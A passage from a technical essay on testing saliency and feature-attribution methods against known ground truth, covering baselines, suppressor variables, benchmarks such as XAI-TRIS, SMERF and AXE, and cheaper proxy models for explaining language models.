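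| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

For a black pixel, gradient times input changes from 0 to −2. The shift moves the entire score from white pixels to black ones.

Kindermans and colleagues repeated this with a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. Both versions classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different ones. They argue that a reliable method should have "input invariance", meaning that a transformation with no effect on the model's output should have no effect on the map.

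The changed scores are not miscalculated, however. On the shifted scale, zero means white, so a zero baseline now compares the image with a white one. A white pixel makes no difference to that comparison, and a black pixel lowers the output by 2. The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. If both the input and the baseline $x'$ move by $m$, the shift cancels:

$$w_i\big[(x_i+m_i)-(x'_i+m_i)\big]=w_i(x_i-x'_i).$$

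Kindermans and colleagues tried a version of this reply, using the lowest pixel value in the dataset as the baseline for every pixel. It worked for the uniform shift. They then added a checkerboard to every image and corrected the biases again, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. The lowest-value baseline failed because a single value cannot follow a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. A baseline made from a black image with the same checkerboard added would cancel the shift, as would one made from each pixel's average value, so the result does not defeat the reply in general.

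The practical difficulty remains for anyone who receives a network without knowing how its developers prepared the data. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to choose a shift so that gradient times input would give a misleading map for one particular digit. In the model with one weight, a shift of 2.5 and a bias of −5 would raise the white pixel's score from 2 to 7 while leaving the output at 2.

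The summation test has the same weakness if its true map is always weight times value. The white pixel's true score would then be 2 in the original model and 0 in the shifted one, where the whole output comes from the constant. Gradient times input would pass on both models. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would fail on the shifted model, even though its map, unlike that of gradient times input, stayed the same. The tester can avoid this by calculating the true map from the same baseline as the method and shifting that baseline with the data.

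### An input that only cancels noise

A baseline determines how much of the output belongs to an input, but the input may still have no relation to the thing that the model predicts. Suppose that a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two measurements, one of which contains only noise $n$:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The best model is $x_1-x_2$, which equals the signal $s$ exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, the output is 1, and the contributions are 4 and −3. The true map therefore gives $x_2$ a score three times the size of the output, even though a model with only $x_2$ could do no better than guess. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

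*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. Its saliency map will then mark sex as important, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. To prevent such conclusions, the paper proposes that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target.

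By this standard, many popular methods fail even on a two-input classifier. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived their scores for a case in which only $x_1$ carries information about the class, and the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best classifier have the ratio

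$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

With $c=0.8$ and $\sigma_1=3\sigma_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative input's. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all credit the suppressor. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, but its own definition gives the familiar $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ for a linear model.)

The suppressor $x_2$ also counts as important in a test that removes inputs and measures the increase in error, because removing it raises the classifier's expected squared error by $w_1^2c^2\sigma_1^2$.

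The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero use the correlations in the data as well as the model. The simplest is the pattern method, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together:

$$\phi_i=\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_i,f(x)\big).$$

If the signal in the first example has a variance of 1 and is independent of the noise, the pattern is (1, 0) for every input, whatever the variance of the noise. Its mean absolute error against the contributions (4, −3) is 3, on an output of 1, so the pattern method would fail a summation test because it works as its designers intended.

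### Benchmarks that take the data as the standard

In the 2021 study, Wilming and colleagues also generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal occupied the two left corners, and a distracting pattern occupied the two upper corners. The upper right corner therefore held no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to cancel the distraction in the upper left. They trained linear classifiers and measured the probability that a pixel with class signal scores higher in a saliency map than one without. This probability is 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

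At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and two permutation methods scored only about 0.6. The permutation methods shuffle the values of one input across the dataset and record how much worse the model performs. The pattern method scored close to 1. This result partly follows from the benchmark's design, because the benchmark treats the location of the signal as the correct answer and, for this linear problem, the covariance is an estimate of the signal pattern.

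*XAI-TRIS* extended the question to non-linear tasks, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in each dataset. Clark and colleagues placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures on three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a figure is correlated with the noise underneath the figure and can act as a suppressor.

Smoothing the noise seems to have helped the classifiers. On the linear task, logistic regression reached an accuracy of 89.7% with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the figures had a smaller share in the smoothed images (2% against 3%). The saliency maps, however, usually matched the figures less well when the noise was smooth. None of the 16 saliency methods was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern method to neural networks, did well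 on the linear task but poorly when the figures moved around the image.

Clark and colleagues count scores on the background as false positives. But if a classifier uses the background to cancel noise, a faithful map has to mark it. The benchmark cannot distinguish such a map from one that marks the background by mistake, because the true contributions in a trained network are unknown. They are known for the logistic regression, so a tester could score the same maps against weight times value and find out how many of the supposed false positives accurately reflected what the model did.

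Another task shows a problem with the statistical definition itself. Every image contains both figures, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. A pixel in the T is bright equally often in both classes, so its brightness alone gives no information about the class. The strict definition would therefore make it as unimportant as a suppressor.

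Clark and colleagues nevertheless count both figures as important, and wrongly state that this agrees with the statistical definition. They also allow for inputs that are related to the target "by construction", which would cover the figures but lets the experimenter decide which inputs count. Counting every input that is informative in combination with others would not exclude suppressors either, because $x_2$ is very informative once $x_1$ is known.

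#### Removing suppressors from local explanations

In 2025, Gjølbye and colleagues proposed PatternLocal, a method designed to remove suppressors from explanations of non-linear models. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, for example from LIME. It then replaces each weight with a score based on the covariance between the corresponding input element and the approximation's output, with data near that input having more influence.

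They illustrate the problem with two signals and one source of noise:

$$x_1=s_1+n,\qquad x_2=s_2-n,\qquad x_3=n.$$

The class is the sign of $s_1s_2$, which a model can recover as the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. If $s_1=3$ and $s_2=1$, the gradient of this product is (1, 3, 2), so the suppressor $x_3$ scores higher than $x_1$. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a PatternLocal score of exactly zero for $x_3$. But their derivation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so it is exact only if the "nearby" data include the whole dataset, weighted equally. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores become proportional to the weights of the linear approximation, and the suppressor's score is again nonzero.

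On *XAI-TRIS*, PatternLocal did much better than the other saliency methods on the two non-linear tasks tested, although edge detectors matched or beat it when the figures moved over smoothed noise. As smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise in a smaller experiment with the matching task, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal remained stable. This is the most direct evidence that PatternLocal reduces the effect of suppressors.

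The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were more mixed. The table gives the average earth mover's distance (EMD) and importance mass error (IME), first for the complete maps and then only for scores above 0.9 on a normalised scale. Lower values are better.

| Method | EMD, all scores | IME, all scores | EMD, above 0.9 | IME, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
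| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal was hardly better than LIME on complete maps, and integrated gradients did better than both. When only the highest scores were compared, PatternLocal had the lowest earth mover's distance of any method, but about 83% of its weight lay outside the lesions. Integrated gradients put less weight outside the lesions on average, though its results varied widely from scan to scan. These results do not support the claim by Gjølbye and colleagues that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods".

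They also tuned each method's settings on validation images whose right answers they knew. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several other methods had none. Someone explaining a real diagnosis couldn't tune a method this way, because they would have no known lesion map to tune against.

### Faithful to the model, misleading about the data

A map that credits the suppressor describes the model correctly. If a faulty sensor reports $x_2$ as 5 instead of 3, the output of $x_1-x_2$ falls from 1 to −1. In the medical example, entering the wrong sex could change the diagnosis. For someone who maintains the model, leaving out the suppressor would be the more dangerous mistake, because a hospital that saw a score of zero for sex might stop checking the entry.

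The same map misleads a researcher who is looking for signs of the disease. The researcher cannot tell from the size or sign of the suppressor's score that the input is unrelated to the target, and selecting only the highest scores does not help when the suppressor has the largest weight.

Covariance can mislead in the opposite way. If we add a third measurement $x_3=s+u$ to the model $x_1-x_2$, where $u$ is separate noise, and give it a weight of zero, the contributions are (4, −3, 0), but the covariances with the output are (1, 0, 1). The pattern method gives $x_3$ the same score as $x_1$, although the model ignores $x_3$. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate covariance with the output of a local approximation to the model, because using the true label would explain the task instead of the model. This choice ties the map more closely to the model, but an ignored input that is correlated with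 the output can still get a high score.

### The claim that a summation test supports

The basic summation test cannot settle the dispute about suppressors because it has no target variable. The tester chooses some weights and an input, and nothing in the experiment determines whether a pixel is related to a disease or a class of object. With a black baseline, for example, a good result can support the claim that the method correctly divides the difference between this image's sum and a black image's sum among the pixels, but not the claim that the highest-scoring pixels are evidence for anything outside the model.

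A bad result counts against a method only if the true map contains the quantity that the method is meant to estimate.

Two small additions would make the test more informative. Running a method on both $2x$ and the shifted copy $2x+2$ would show whether the software moves the baseline with the data. Adding a target and a set of generated inputs to the model $x_1-x_2$ would show which kind of importance a method measures. For the input (4, 3), a method that divides the output among the inputs relative to a baseline of zero should return (4, −3). A method that measures each input's covariance with the output should return (1, 0) if the signal's variance is 1.

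## What a result on the proxy says about a trained network

A weighted sum is a neural network without hidden layers, so one failure on a sum refutes the claim that a saliency method works on any network, provided that the true map contains the quantity the method is meant to estimate. Passing is much weaker evidence for the claim, because several methods that all pass on a sum disagree with each other once the tester caps the sum's output.

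Passing the summation test can be weaker evidence about a method than failing it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being sound on deep networks, every sound method passes the test, and 80% of unsound methods pass too. A pass then raises the chance that the method is sound to only 56%, while a failure lowers it to zero. But if the test uses unusual masks or inputs that make 10% of sound methods fail too, a failure lowers the chance only to 33%.

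### A method that works on a sum but not on a network

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, found a real example of a success that did not transfer. The method is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes the output score backwards only through positive terms. If input $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to the total of unit $j$, and that unit has the score $R_j$, the input gets

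$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j,$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. On a linear model, Mamalakis and colleagues report, the method marked only the inputs that raised the output. On a trained network, it also marked inputs that lowered the output, and gave them the same sign as the others.

Two versions of one function show how this can happen. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero or more, $x_1-x_2$ equals $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\,2x_2)$. The table uses the input (2, 1), which gives an output of 1.

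| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in both versions, baseline 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Positive-terms method on $x_1-x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Positive-terms method on the version with hidden units | ⅔ | ⅓ |

In the version with hidden units, the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 2. The second is subtracted, so the method ignores it and gives the whole score to the first. The first unit received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets a third of the score even though $x_2$ lowers the output. Two hidden units are enough to produce this fault, and Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that it becomes more likely as models become more complex.

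### Failures that come from the test

A failure on the proxy can also be misleading. Hierarchical perturbation with an average fill returns an empty map for an unweighted sum. But averaging a region of a photograph removes outlines and textures, which can lower a classifier's output considerably, so the empty map is not evidence against using the method on photographs.

The choice of masks can matter just as much. In the earlier disc example, RISE hid each pixel independently, and the sampling noise obscured the disc. Suppose instead that RISE hides patches independently, again with 8,000 masks, and that four patches each supply a quarter of a sum's output. With $p=0.5$, those four patches score higher than the others by an eighth of the output, which is about 16 times the standard error of a single score. The failure on the disc is a fair warning about single-pixel masks, but few people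 use RISE with such masks.

### A network that learns a known sum

To get closer to ordinary use, a tester can train a network on a known rule and compare its saliency maps with that rule. Mamalakis and colleagues did this with an invented climate problem. The inputs were sea surface temperatures at 458 grid points around the globe, expressed as deviations from the seasonal average. The output was an additive function,

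$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i),\qquad C_i(0)=0.$$

Each curve $C_i$ has six straight pieces with random slopes, and neighbouring points have similar curves. Every curve passes through zero, so $C_i(x_i)$ is the exact contribution of point $i$ relative to an average temperature.

A network with six hidden layers was trained on 900,000 randomly generated temperature maps with the same correlations between places as real observations. On another 100,000 such maps, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

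Mamalakis and colleagues measured the correlation between each saliency map and the true contributions. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation all averaged about 0.8. The gradient and SmoothGrad averaged about zero.

A summation model could have predicted the gradient's failure, but only if its inputs resembled the trained network's. The values in the four-pixel image were all positive and similar in size, so the gradient map had a correlation of 0.99 with the true map. Temperature deviations are negative about half the time, and a negative value reverses the sign of the contribution but not of the weight.

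Occlusion's average correlation of 0.8 is harder to interpret. On $F$ itself, occlusion would return every $C_i(x_i)$ exactly, because the terms don't interact. On the network, it still correctly measures how much the output changes when one input is set to zero, so the gap between 0.8 and 1 must come from differences between the network and $F$, not from a fault in occlusion. The linear regression is a clearer example. Gradient times input gives the exact contributions of a linear model, but its maps had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the true contributions, because the regression approximated $F$ poorly.

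It may seem surprising that a network can predict so well and still differ from $F$ in its contributions. Correlated inputs make this possible. Suppose that the true rule is $x_1+x_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, but the network learns $2x_1$. The share of the variation it explains is

$$R^2=1-\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.98$, this is 99%, even though the network ignores $x_2$. Neighbouring sea temperatures may be less correlated than that, but a network can still shift some of the contribution from one grid point to the next without losing much accuracy.

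Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the network only approximates $F$, and consider the comparison fair only if its predictions are nearly perfect. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a follow-up, uses a convolutional network that misclassified fewer than 1% of its test images. It sets the same condition and argues that any remaining deviation from the known contributions should then come mostly from the saliency methods. High accuracy alone cannot guarantee this when the inputs are correlated.

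### Rules that involve several objects

The climate function has no interactions. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) uses rules that have them. Its benchmark, SMERF, consists of 64 × 64 pixel images that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box on a black background. In the two simple rules, one object determines the class. The five complex rules combine several objects. In one of them, the small box determines the class if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

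Kim and colleagues measured each network's accuracy separately for every combination of objects that its rule covered. Accuracy was 100% for most combinations and never below 90%. This is a better check than overall accuracy because two combinations may differ in only one object, and comparing them shows whether that object affects the prediction.

A saliency map counted as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects. On the simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. On the complex rules, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation were close to the threshold, and the other methods did worse. Only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination for one of the five complex rules, and no method did so for the other four.

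The networks for the complex rules were also larger, which could have contributed to the drop. But Kim and colleagues found a similar drop with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, so network size is unlikely to be the main cause.

Some of the errors may come from how the true map is defined. Under one rule, the large box determines whether the letter matters. For an image with the large box and a B but no small box, the true map marks only the large box, even though the B would change the class if that box were hidden. If the network's score for the second class is 0 for this image, 0 for the box alone, 1 for the letter alone and 0.5 for a blank image, the exact Shapley values are −0.75 for the box and 0.25 for the letter. A quarter of the total absolute score then lies on an object that the true map treats as irrelevant. This does not explain why some methods gave the letter more than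 the box. This type of image produced the lowest score for 13 of the 15 methods.

The maps' similarity across rules may matter more to a user than their average score. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from the maps alone which rule the network was following.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still classified 93% to 99% of the images correctly, but the saliency scores fell again. Even on the simple rules, every method scored far below the threshold on at least one combination. Kim and colleagues conclude that results on the artificial images give roughly "an optimistic upper bound" for more realistic ones. This is reasonable for backgrounds, but artificial tests aren't always easier. In *XAI-Units*, integrated gradients had a larger error on the hand-built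 cancellation network than on a trained one.

### Photographs with planted clues

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the birds themselves gave no information about the label. They then altered every image with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture, so a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration.

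Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, so they must have relied almost entirely on the alteration. A good saliency map should put nearly all of its score in the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there, but a uniform map would have put 40% there, because the regions covered that much of the image on average.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the region as relevant in images without the alteration, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Perturbation methods can hide an existing watermark but cannot easily create a missing one.

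The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They examined the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each word. Some researchers interpret these weights as importance scores. The network classified more than 97% of reviews correctly, but only 8.6% of its attention was on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. One possible reason is that the network processes the whole review before it assigns attention, so information about an article may already have spread to the words around it.

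One recommendation is to do a "dry run" before explaining a real network, by training similar networks that have to use a known feature and checking that the chosen method finds it. This tests the method on the kind of input and network it will be used on, which a summation model can't do.

### When the network does not follow the intended rule

All three benchmarks use trained networks, so their true maps depend on what those networks learned. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that standard machine learning theory doesn't guarantee that a network uses every relevant feature according to its true importance.

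Earlier benchmarks had this problem. One used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label, and was based on the assumption that the network relied only on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also classify the animals without the background. They raise a related objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which combines objects and backgrounds from different photographs. If both always match the label, a network may use only one of them, and a map that highlights only that one may be correct.

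Newer benchmarks check the network more carefully, but some uncertainty remains:

| Benchmark | Evidence that the network follows the rule | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Climate function | Explains over 99% of the variation in the output | How the network divides contributions among correlated grid points |
| SMERF | High accuracy on every combination of objects | Which parts of an object the network uses |
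| Planted clues | Accuracy impossible without the clue | Which pixels in the altered region the network uses, and how much |

A network might recognise a box by one corner. A map that marked only that corner would pass the SMERF test, but so would one that marked only the opposite corner. Zhang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in *AttributionLab* by setting the weights by hand, which made the network less realistic.

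### Tests without a true map

Rawal and colleagues propose a method, AXE, that doesn't need a true map. It tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output. For each prediction, AXE takes the $n$ highest-ranked features and finds the $k$ data points most similar to the input on those features alone. The explanation scores well if the model gives most of these neighbours the same prediction as the input.

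In the example for AXE, a model predicts 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. Points with a similar $x_1$ nearly all have the same prediction, so an explanation that marks $x_1$ as important scores about 1. Points with a similar $x_2$ are split evenly between the two predictions, so an explanation that marks $x_2$ as important scores about 0.5. AXE uses only real data points, so it avoids the unnatural inputs that perturbation creates.

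This is useful when a model is designed to behave deceptively on unnatural inputs. Rawal and colleagues tested ten models that decided by a protected attribute, such as race, but caused LIME or SHAP to name a harmless feature instead. AXE rated the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten cases, while one perturbation-based measure failed in three cases and another failed in seven. However, they wrote the explanations by hand, with one feature clearly ranked first in each, so the experiment didn't test finer differences.

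They also argue that comparison with a linear model's coefficients can't distinguish very different models. Whether the weights are (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), any map with two positive scores, the first higher than the second, gets a perfect score for rank and sign. This is a good argument against rank and sign metrics, but not against using known contributions as ground truth. For the input (1, 1), the map (0.99, 0.01) has a mean absolute error of 0 on the first model and 0.485 on the second.

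AXE also has a weakness that a summation test does not. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is almost an exact copy of $x_1$. An explanation that lists $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ would score nearly as well as the correct one. AXE would also give a low score to an explanation that put a suppressor variable first, even if the model relied on it heavily. Both problems arise because AXE measures how well the listed features predict the model's output across the data, which can differ from how the model calculates that output. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) extends AXE to evaluate whether explanations can distinguish between models that predict about equally well.

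Another option is a well-known test that removes the highest-scoring features and trains a new network on what is left. If the map is good, the new network's accuracy should fall. Cai and colleagues show that a good map can fail this test because features with large negative scores stay in the data, and the new network can learn from them. They suggest keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest.

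### Checking whether a cheaper language model can stand in

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) address the problem of transfer by testing the stand-in against the model it replaces. They want to explain expensive language models with LIME and KernelSHAP, which may need 1,000 model calls for a single explanation. They therefore run these methods on a cheaper language model and use the result to explain the expensive one. They call the cheaper model a "proxy", but its contributions are unknown, so it can't provide the ground truth for a proxy model test.

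Before using the cheaper model for a task, they compare the two models' explanations on up to 50 examples. An explanation's fidelity, $q$, is the accuracy with which its simple linear model predicts the expensive model's answers to altered inputs. For each example, they calculate

$$d_i=q_{\text{cheap}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{expensive}}(x_i),$$

where the subscript shows which model produced the explanation. They accept the cheaper model if a 99% confidence interval for the average of $d_i$ lies entirely above zero. Even then, they use its explanation for a particular input only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, they pay for an explanation from the expensive model.

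In experiments with 12 language models, 98.9% of the cheaper models that passed this screening reached the required fidelity. For GPT-4o, the most expensive model, the procedure cut costs by up to about 88%. When Liu and colleagues used the cheaper models' explanations to remove unimportant examples from prompts, they achieved on average 91.7% of the reduction that GPT-4o's own explanations allowed.

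The screening shows that one explanation is nearly as good as another, but both could be wrong. If LIME misrepresents the expensive model, an explanation from the cheaper model can be similarly inaccurate and still pass. As with any surrogate, high fidelity doesn't guarantee that the contributions are correct. Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to agree less on tasks that need difficult reasoning. All 12 models date from 2024, so newer ones would need to be tested separately.

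A summation model doesn't imitate the network, so a tester can't screen it in the same way. But the tester can check whether the network behaves like a sum on a particular image by hiding two regions separately and then together. In a sum, the drop in output from hiding both regions equals the total of the two separate drops. If the network's joint drop differs from that total, a good result on a summation model is little help in judging a saliency map of that image.

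### What to report

A report of a proxy test should give enough detail for readers to judge whether the result applies to their own network. The table shows what this could look like for RISE and the image of a disc.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Sum of all pixels, each with weight 1 |
| Inputs and masks | 256 × 256 image, black except for a disc of 800 pixels of value 1; 8,000 masks that keep each pixel with probability 0.5 |
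| Baseline | Hidden pixels set to 0 |
| Reference map | Weight times value, which here is the image itself |
| Metric | Mean absolute error about 400, against 0.012 for a map of zeros; Pearson correlation about 0.01; no rescaling |
| Range of complexity | One additive model, without interactions or saturation |

The result is a reason to avoid single-pixel masks on an image like this one, but it does not show how RISE performs with its usual coarse masks on a classifier. To extend the last row, the tester could run the same method on a capped sum, a product, a network with hand-set weights and a network trained on a planted clue, and report the first of these on which it fails.
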